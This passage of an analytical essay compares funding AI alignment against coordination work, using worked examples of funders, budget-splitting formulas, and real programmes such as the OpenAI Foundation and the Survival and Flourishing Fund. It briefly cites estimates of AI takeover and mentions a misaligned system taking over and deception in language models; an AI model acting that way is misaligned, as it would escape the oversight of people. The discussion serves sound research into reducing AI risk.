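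The division is less clear when a failure needs both a human and an AI system, as when a dishonest board buys software that will hide losses from shareholders. A funder should count such cases towards both programmes when comparing them, but shouldn't add the two gains together when estimating their combined effect.

### Uncertainty about r

Few people should be as confident as Nadia or Tom. Priya, another funder with £100 million, accepts the basic formulas but thinks r is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.2. Both gains are linear in r, so she can use the average, 0.55. Funding alignment then gains 0.73 points on average, and funding coordination gains 0.43. Priya should fund alignment, although she thinks there is an even chance that coordination would have been better. She should switch to coordination only if she is more than 77 per cent sure that r is 0.2.

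She could also learn more before spending the money. If a study revealed the true value of r, she would fund alignment in half of all cases and gain 0.94, and coordination in the other half and gain 0.77. The average is 0.85, about 0.12 points more than she expects without the study. This difference is the value of the information. If every pound brings the same gain and the study doesn't delay her grant for long, it is worth up to about £14.5 million of her £100 million. Other funders with the same doubts could share the cost, since they could all use the result.

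But a weak study may be worth nothing. Suppose a study has a 75 per cent chance of being right, whichever value it supports. If it supports 0.2, Priya becomes 75 per cent confident in that value, which is not enough to change her choice. If it supports 0.9, she would fund alignment anyway. A study that is right 90 per cent of the time is worth about 0.07 points. The 2026 experiments with groups of AI agents are probably too weak for her purpose, because none of them started with agents known to be aligned. A grant can also provide evidence, and 80,000 Hours counts what people learn from working on an unexplored problem as one of the benefits of choosing it.

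Such estimates are also unstable. Christiano has published his probabilities for several bad outcomes from AI, but warns that he might say 50 per cent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after, usually without new evidence. He advises readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure. If an estimate of r varies about as much, it will sometimes be above 0.36 and sometimes below, and a funder who follows it strictly will keep switching programmes.

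### Dividing a budget

So far every pound given to a programme has brought the same gain, which makes it best to put the whole budget into one programme. In practice funders usually take the best opportunities first, so later pounds achieve less. Suppose the full £100 million would still bring the gains calculated above, but the gain grows with the square root of spending. A quarter of the money then brings half the gain. If A and C are the gains from spending everything on alignment or on coordination, and a is the share that goes to alignment, then

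total gain = A√a + C√(1 − a)

The total is highest when the next pound would do equally well in both programmes, as in Oehlsen's rule. This happens when a/(1 − a) = (A/C)². Nadia should then give 99 per cent of her money to alignment, Tom 31 per cent and Priya 74 per cent. Tom funds some alignment work even though he ranks it below coordination, because the best alignment projects are better than the last coordination projects he would otherwise fund.

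Priya's share is 74 per cent, which is higher than 65 per cent, the average of Nadia's and Tom's shares. She should average the gains before calculating the split. Dividing the money raises her expected gain from 0.73 points to 0.85. Because a divided budget is never entirely wrong, dividing the money also reduces what she would gain by learning r before allocating it, from 0.12 points to 0.09.

The square root belongs to a common family of curves in which the value of the next pound is proportional to spending raised to the power −η. A higher η means that returns diminish faster, and the square root has η = 0.5. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy used η = 0.375 for grants through the charity evaluator GiveWell but usually assumes that returns to grantmaking are logarithmic (η = 1). The post derives such curves from the supply of opportunities.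 With η = 0.5, for example, a funder that halves the value per pound it requires will find enough projects to spend four times as much money.

Logarithmic returns mean that every doubling of spending adds the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt argues that this is often a good approximation for research on a problem of unknown difficulty. If nobody knows whether a solution will cost £1 million or £1 billion, each doubling of spending may be about equally likely to produce it.

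| Returns | Nadia (r = 0.9) | Tom (r = 0.2) | Priya (even odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.375 | 99.8% | 26% | 80% |
| Square root, η = 0.5 | 99% | 31% | 74% |
| Logarithmic, η = 1 | 91% | 40% | 63% |

The table shows the share of each budget that should go to alignment. For logarithmic returns, the gains from the basic formulas serve as the relative value of one doubling in each programme. All three funders move closer to an even split as returns diminish faster, but Nadia always gives most of her money to alignment and Tom most of his to coordination.

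Some coordination work may have increasing returns, at least up to a point. Suppose an inspection system for an AI treaty costs £80 million and is useless until it is complete. Tom's 69 per cent would achieve nothing, so he should either pay the full £80 million or give nothing. Neglect is then a poor reason to give, since the first pound spent in a neglected field may be the least useful. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder therefore replaced neglectedness with "leverage". According to the EA Forum, leverage describes how existing work changes the value of more work, and it can also handle constant or increasing returns.

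Funders also need to know whether a curve describes their own programme or a whole field. If it describes the field, the calculated share is a target for everyone's combined spending. If two thirds of all the money already goes to alignment and Tom thinks the right share is 31 per cent, he should give his entire budget to coordination, unless part of it would be enough to bring the field to his target.

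### Common mistakes

Funders can use sensible estimates and still reach the wrong priority through a few common mistakes.

- *Counting one risk twice.* Suppose a company afraid of falling behind releases a misaligned system that takes over. A funder could count this under direct takeover and again under structural risk. Christiano has estimated a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover and a 20 per cent chance that most people will die within ten years of powerful AI. The chance that at least one of these happens is 31 per cent, not 42, because 11 points belong to both. Critch avoids this mistake in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, where he gives a 35 per cent chance of extinction through loss of control and an additional 50 per cent through the gradual automation of industry. When a reader asked about overlap, he explained that if loss of control leads to extinction by way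 of automated industry, he counts it only in the 35 per cent.

- *Counting crowding twice.* The example's 5 per cent is already the effect of the next £100 million on a field of a certain size. Reducing it again because "alignment is crowded" would penalise the field twice. Work that companies do for commercial reasons can cause the same error. 80,000 Hours usually leaves such indirect effort out of its measure of neglectedness and gives the problem a lower tractability score instead, since others will already have tried many of the promising approaches. A funder can include the companies' work in either factor but shouldn't deduct it in full from both.

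- *Reading a cause as a remedy.* Someone might accept (a) completely, set r at 1 and conclude that alignment must come first. But if the available alignment programme removed only 1 per cent of the risk, it would gain 0.20 points out of 20. A coordination programme that could also prevent these catastrophes might gain 0.96.

- *Using average value in place of marginal value.* Suppose the £600 million that alignment receives in the crowded version of the example removes 6 points of risk. The average is 1 point per £100 million, but Nadia's next £100 million would still remove only 0.31. A field's past success can show that its methods work, but by itself it doesn't show what another grant would achieve.

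- *Changing the definition halfway through.* A funder might credit alignment with reducing all 20 points of risk and then call it neglected because few people study deception in language models. 80,000 Hours advises using the same definition of a problem for its scale and its neglectedness. It also warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to look better than a broad one, so a fair comparison would set the best alignment project against the best coordination project, or one whole field against the other.

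## What funders and research programmes have chosen

Unlike Nadia, Tom and Priya, real funders rarely publish a value for r, but they do publish priorities, amounts and reasons. A reason implies one of the three answers only if it is about what would happen once AI systems, or agents of every kind, served their principals. Many published reasons are about something else, such as bioterrorism or a shortage of independent researchers, and would be equally good whichever answer is right.

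### Why resilience became a fourth pillar

In May 2026, more than 100 people from AI companies, universities, governments and civil society met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the result. It adds a fourth pillar, societal resilience, to the three in the 2025 edition, which were assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after release.

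Their reason is that incidents of misuse and malfunction have increased, which shows that prevention alone is not enough. Prevention is especially hard with models that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards. These models trail the best closed models by an estimated 3 to 12 months. If a closed model becomes able to find a new kind of software flaw in January, criminals may have an unrestricted model with the same ability sometime between April and the following January, and defenders have until then to make repairs.

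This argument is mainly about misuse, so it doesn't depend on whether structural risk reduces to alignment. Someone who is certain of (a) should still want the repairs.

The requests under the new pillar fall into three groups. The first is monitoring, which includes tracing where models and AI-generated content come from and measuring how far developers have automated their own research. The second is incident response, for which companies and countries could pool reports as aircraft manufacturers pool accident data. The third is infrastructure for AI agents, such as identity credentials, reputation systems and ways to make contracts.

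The work on agents comes closest to answer (c). Casper and Mindermann want institutions for agents partly because economic competition and cultural displacement could gradually disempower people, citing Kulveit and colleagues. But this concern is a small part of a long list, which is mostly about attacks, abuse and faulty systems.

They also say that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but market incentives were too weak to make companies act. In work against AI-generated sexual abuse images, for example, the science is comparatively mature and the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt it. More research would do little there, whatever the cause of the harm. The statement doesn't cover policy research, so it can't be used to compare policy research with the research it does cover. The contributors also disagree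 about how to rank the research goals they list. A funder can therefore use the statement to find good projects, but not to decide how to divide funding.

### Alignment work without answer (a)

Google DeepMind concentrates on alignment without believing that alignment is enough. Shah and colleagues call structural risks "a much bigger category", say that these risks often need individual remedies, and describe technical solutions as only half of the picture. They therefore reject the remedy claim, at least as a general rule, but leave the causal claim open. Their own plan still focuses on misuse and misalignment.

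The choice follows from what a developer can do and how soon. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that very powerful systems will exist by 2030, so they prefer measures that engineers can quickly add to current training methods. An international inspectorate cannot be added this way. A team with the same skills and deadline would probably make the same choice whether r was 0.2 or 0.9.

A footnote in their paper also shows how labels can distort comparisons between budgets. Critch and Krueger use "multi-multi alignment" for the problem of getting several AI systems to serve several principals. Shah and colleagues would count most harms from failures of this kind as structural risks. The same project on AI negotiators for rival governments could therefore appear as alignment in one budget and structural risk in another.

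The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a fund called the Alignment Project. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI's contribution brought the fund to more than £27 million and makes up a little over a fifth of it. Grants are typically between £50,000 and £1 million, so £27 million could pay for between 27 and 540 projects.

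OpenAI said it contributed mainly because independent teams can explore ideas that don't fit one company's plans, and because some research should remain useful even if today's dominant methods stop working as systems improve. These are arguments for variety within alignment research, and they imply none of the three answers. The fund also supports economics and game theory, which often study many agents at once, so some of its grants may go to work that another funder would call cooperative AI.

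### The OpenAI Foundation's wider programme

Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, leads the resilience work of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a 26 per cent stake in the company. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he recalls that OpenAI's early team thought the benefits of AI depended primarily on solving technical alignment. He now considers alignment "only one part of the puzzle".

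Most of the reasons he gives are compatible with (a), though this sounds like a rejection of it. He says that malicious people could use AI to create pathogens or attack critical infrastructure, and that researchers know too little about how AI affects the young. Answer (a) is about structural catastrophes and doesn't deny either point.

The programme has four areas: biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and young people. In cybersecurity, Zaremba argues from neglect. He wants to help organisations that can't afford strong defences, since large companies can pay for their own. His reasons for funding model safety are closer to (b). AI companies already spend heavily on it, so he wants independent institutions to evaluate their models and public infrastructure to verify safe deployment. Such checks are most valuable if a company might not test its own products properly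 or report the results honestly.

The Foundation's work on jobs has more to do with gradual disempowerment. Zaremba regards economic effects as part of resilience, broadly defined, although the Foundation handles them in a separate programme. The Insider's *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников и экономик* gives that programme's budget as $250 million. The programme is meant to fund studies of the labour market, help for people who are losing work, and research into fairer ways to share the gains from AI. Kulveit and colleagues would recognise the concern, but people can support helping displaced workers without believing that faithful agents could cause a catastrophe.

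The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $7.6 million in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). That included $950,000 for research at the University of California, Berkeley, on superalignment, the problem of aligning systems smarter than people. In 2026, the Foundation announced that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs, resilience and community programmes. Zaremba reports that resilience grants worth more than $130 million are close to completion. The Foundation has also made a longer-term commitment of $25 billion to resilience and life sciences together.

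Growth of this size would lead a funder to broaden its programme even if its beliefs stayed the same. Suppose alignment research can use $100 million well and grants beyond that achieve much less. A donor with $7.6 million could sensibly give everything to alignment, while a donor with $1 billion would soon have to fund other work too. The Foundation's move into new areas is therefore weak evidence that it changed its mind about alignment, and Zaremba's explicit statement is better evidence.

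### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund combines judgements

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants for donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its method comes closest to Nadia and Tom's calculations of marginal value. Each of its advisers, called recommenders, specifies how much good another dollar would do at every applicant, given how much money that applicant already has. An algorithm then has the recommenders take turns, each directing some money to the applicant with the highest marginal value by their own figures (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

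If Nadia and Tom were the recommenders, each would direct £50 million. If the value of each programme grows with the square root of spending, and each of them counts what the other has already given, Nadia would keep choosing alignment. Tom would see that alignment already had plenty of money and choose coordination every time. The money would end up split evenly, although Nadia would have given alignment 99 per cent and Tom 31 per cent if each were deciding alone.

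The 2025 round added a simulated recommender that used the average of everyone's functions. For Nadia and Tom, a simple average would give alignment about 74 per cent, the same as Priya's share. The final division thus depends on both the opinions and how the fund combines them, and nobody could infer r from an even split.

Twelve people took part in that round, six in a Main Track and three each in tracks for fairness and freedom. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, they recommended grants totaling $34.33 million. The table shows five of them, in thousands of dollars.

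| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 | 1,607 |
| SecureDNA | 1,423 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |
| FAR AI | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 | 919 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 0 | 7 | 318 | 431 | 756 |
| Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group | 17 | 689 | 0 | 0 | 706 |

The advisers on both tracks were advising the same donor on the same set of applications. The Freedom Track gave MIRI, which warns about the dangers of superintelligence, 34 times as much as the Main Track did. The Main Track gave SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, 18 times as much as the Freedom Track did.

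Some of the gap has little to do with beliefs about risk. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, two of the six Main Track recommenders, run MIRI, and people don't normally assess their own employer. The money for MIRI included a $1,392,000 matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other donors contribute. Applicants who accepted such pledges got a boost in the algorithm, because each dollar would also bring in outside money. An organisation with loyal donors could therefore do better than one with equally good research but no supporters.

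FAR AI, which does technical safety research, got most of its money from the simulated recommender, which uses the average of the recommenders' scores. This can happen to an applicant that all the recommenders like but none ranks first. If one recommender scores three charities 10, 0 and 8 and another scores them 0, 10 and 8, they give their first dollars to the first two charities. The average scores are 5, 5 and 8, so the simulated recommender picks the third.

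Even the totals for whole tracks partly reflect confidence in particular people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected the Freedom Track's recommenders, who included Zvi Mowshowitz, to recommend $2 million to $4 million. They recommended almost $14 million, while the Fairness Track's total was less than $2 million. Tallinn had specified how much he valued deferring to each recommender, and he could adjust the final amounts. Applications that targeted fairness, alone or with freedom, received $14.3 million across all tracks, so a lack of applicants doesn't explain the Fairness Track's small total.

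The Survival and Flourishing Fund's published reasons don't imply an answer. For its 2026 round, it planned to give $10 million to $20 million through the Main Track, in the hope of supporting fairness, freedom and other values that it considers essential to humanity's survival. Individual grants are more suggestive. Kulveit works in the Alignment in Complex Systems group, so a recommender who took gradual disempowerment seriously had a reason to support it. That group and Modeling Cooperation, which received $66,000, together account for about 2 per cent of the round. By a rough count, 15 organisations that work mainly on AI policy and governance received another 27 per cent, about $9.4 million. But governance is useful under all three answers, so these grants don't show which one the recommenders accept.

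### Explanations that do not need r

Each organisation's choices have at least one plausible explanation apart from its view of structural risk.

| Body | Emphasis | Published amount | Answer implied | Other likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus | Technical research, now including resilience | None | None overall, (c) in the part on agents | Many parties had to agree |
| Google DeepMind | Misuse and misalignment | None in the paper | Not (a) as a guide to remedies | A developer's skills and deadline |
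| UK AI Security Institute | Independent alignment research | More than £27 million | None | Mandate within government |
| OpenAI Foundation | Resilience, including model safety | More than $130 million in grants near completion | None overall, (b) in part | Larger budget, stake in OpenAI |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mixed | $34.33 million in 2025 | None | Choice of recommenders, matching pledges |

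The Foundation's $130 million and the Alignment Project's £27 million (about $34 million) are hard to compare, because the Foundation's figure includes model safety, and part of that work is alignment research. The first amount is almost four times the second, but this ratio overstates how much more funding resilience receives than alignment.

Political access probably influenced the Singapore Consensus, whose contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. Casper and Mindermann look for areas of mutual interest, in which competitors lose little by working together. Rival companies can share accident reports with little harm to themselves, whereas a limit on the speed of development would badly hurt some of them. A document that all of them can support will tend to include accident reporting and leave out the limit, even if many contributors privately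 think the limit matters more.

The OpenAI Foundation has the most obvious commercial interest. Observer values the Foundation's stake in OpenAI at around $130 billion, so a 1 per cent fall would cost it $1.3 billion, more than the minimum it plans to give away in a year. An agreement to slow AI development could easily have an effect of that size. None of the four resilience areas is about such agreements, and the Foundation describes the programme as support for "practical technical solutions". This doesn't show that the Foundation chose these areas for financial reasons, since pandemics and cyberattacks are serious dangers that many independent funders also work on. But given its financial interest, we can infer little about what its staff believe from the absence of funding for a slowdown.

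OpenAI itself has gone further in combining resilience with its business. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, it promised water utilities, electricity grid operators, community banks and others $1 billion in subsidised access to its security tools, along with training and technical support. The offer protects essential services, but it also brings OpenAI new users as it prepares to go public, and $1 billion of software access may cost the company far less than $1 billion in grants would.

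### Critch's move into health technology

Individuals also choose work for several reasons. Critch, for example, now works on AI in healthcare. He attributes almost three fifths of the extinction risk he sees to the gradual automation of industry, and he expects companies to pay for alignment research without his help.

Both beliefs are reasons to work on something other than alignment, but only the first has much to do with structural risk. Someone who thought r was high could still leave alignment because the field was crowded. Critch's risk estimate doesn't explain why he chose healthcare either, since a lawyer drafting a treaty or an engineer designing inspection equipment could be working on the same danger. His choice also depends on what he thinks a health technology company can change, and presumably on some confidence that he is the right person to build it.

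### How much the reduction question explains

A useful test is to ask what an organisation would do differently if it changed its mind about r. Google DeepMind would probably keep its technical plan. The OpenAI Foundation would have the same reasons to prepare for pandemics, protect water companies and study young people. The Singapore contributors might add to their work on institutions for agents, but they would still want incident reports. The Alignment Project would still fund alignment, though the government might give it more or less money.

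The answer could matter much more to a funder choosing directly between alignment and coordination. In the example with Nadia and Tom, lowering r from 0.9 to 0.2 multiplies the value of coordination relative to alignment by about 14, or by only about 3 if coordination also works at half strength on the reducible share. By comparison, recommenders in two tracks of the same fund differed by a factor of 34 over MIRI, which shows how large a gap can result from opinions about one organisation, conflicts of interest and the rules for combining votes.

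Views on the reduction question therefore explain little of the difference between these five bodies. Most of the difference comes from concern about misuse, from what each body is able or allowed to do, and, in the Foundation's case, possibly from what it owns. Views on the question may explain more within the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where recommenders can choose between alignment researchers, policy groups and people who study gradual disempowerment.

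The fund could easily test whether the disagreement about r affects where its money goes. Its recommenders already enter a value function for every applicant, so it could also ask each of them what share of structural risk single-single alignment can address. The disagreement would be having an effect if those who gave low figures also favoured coordination work when they considered the applicants equally competent.
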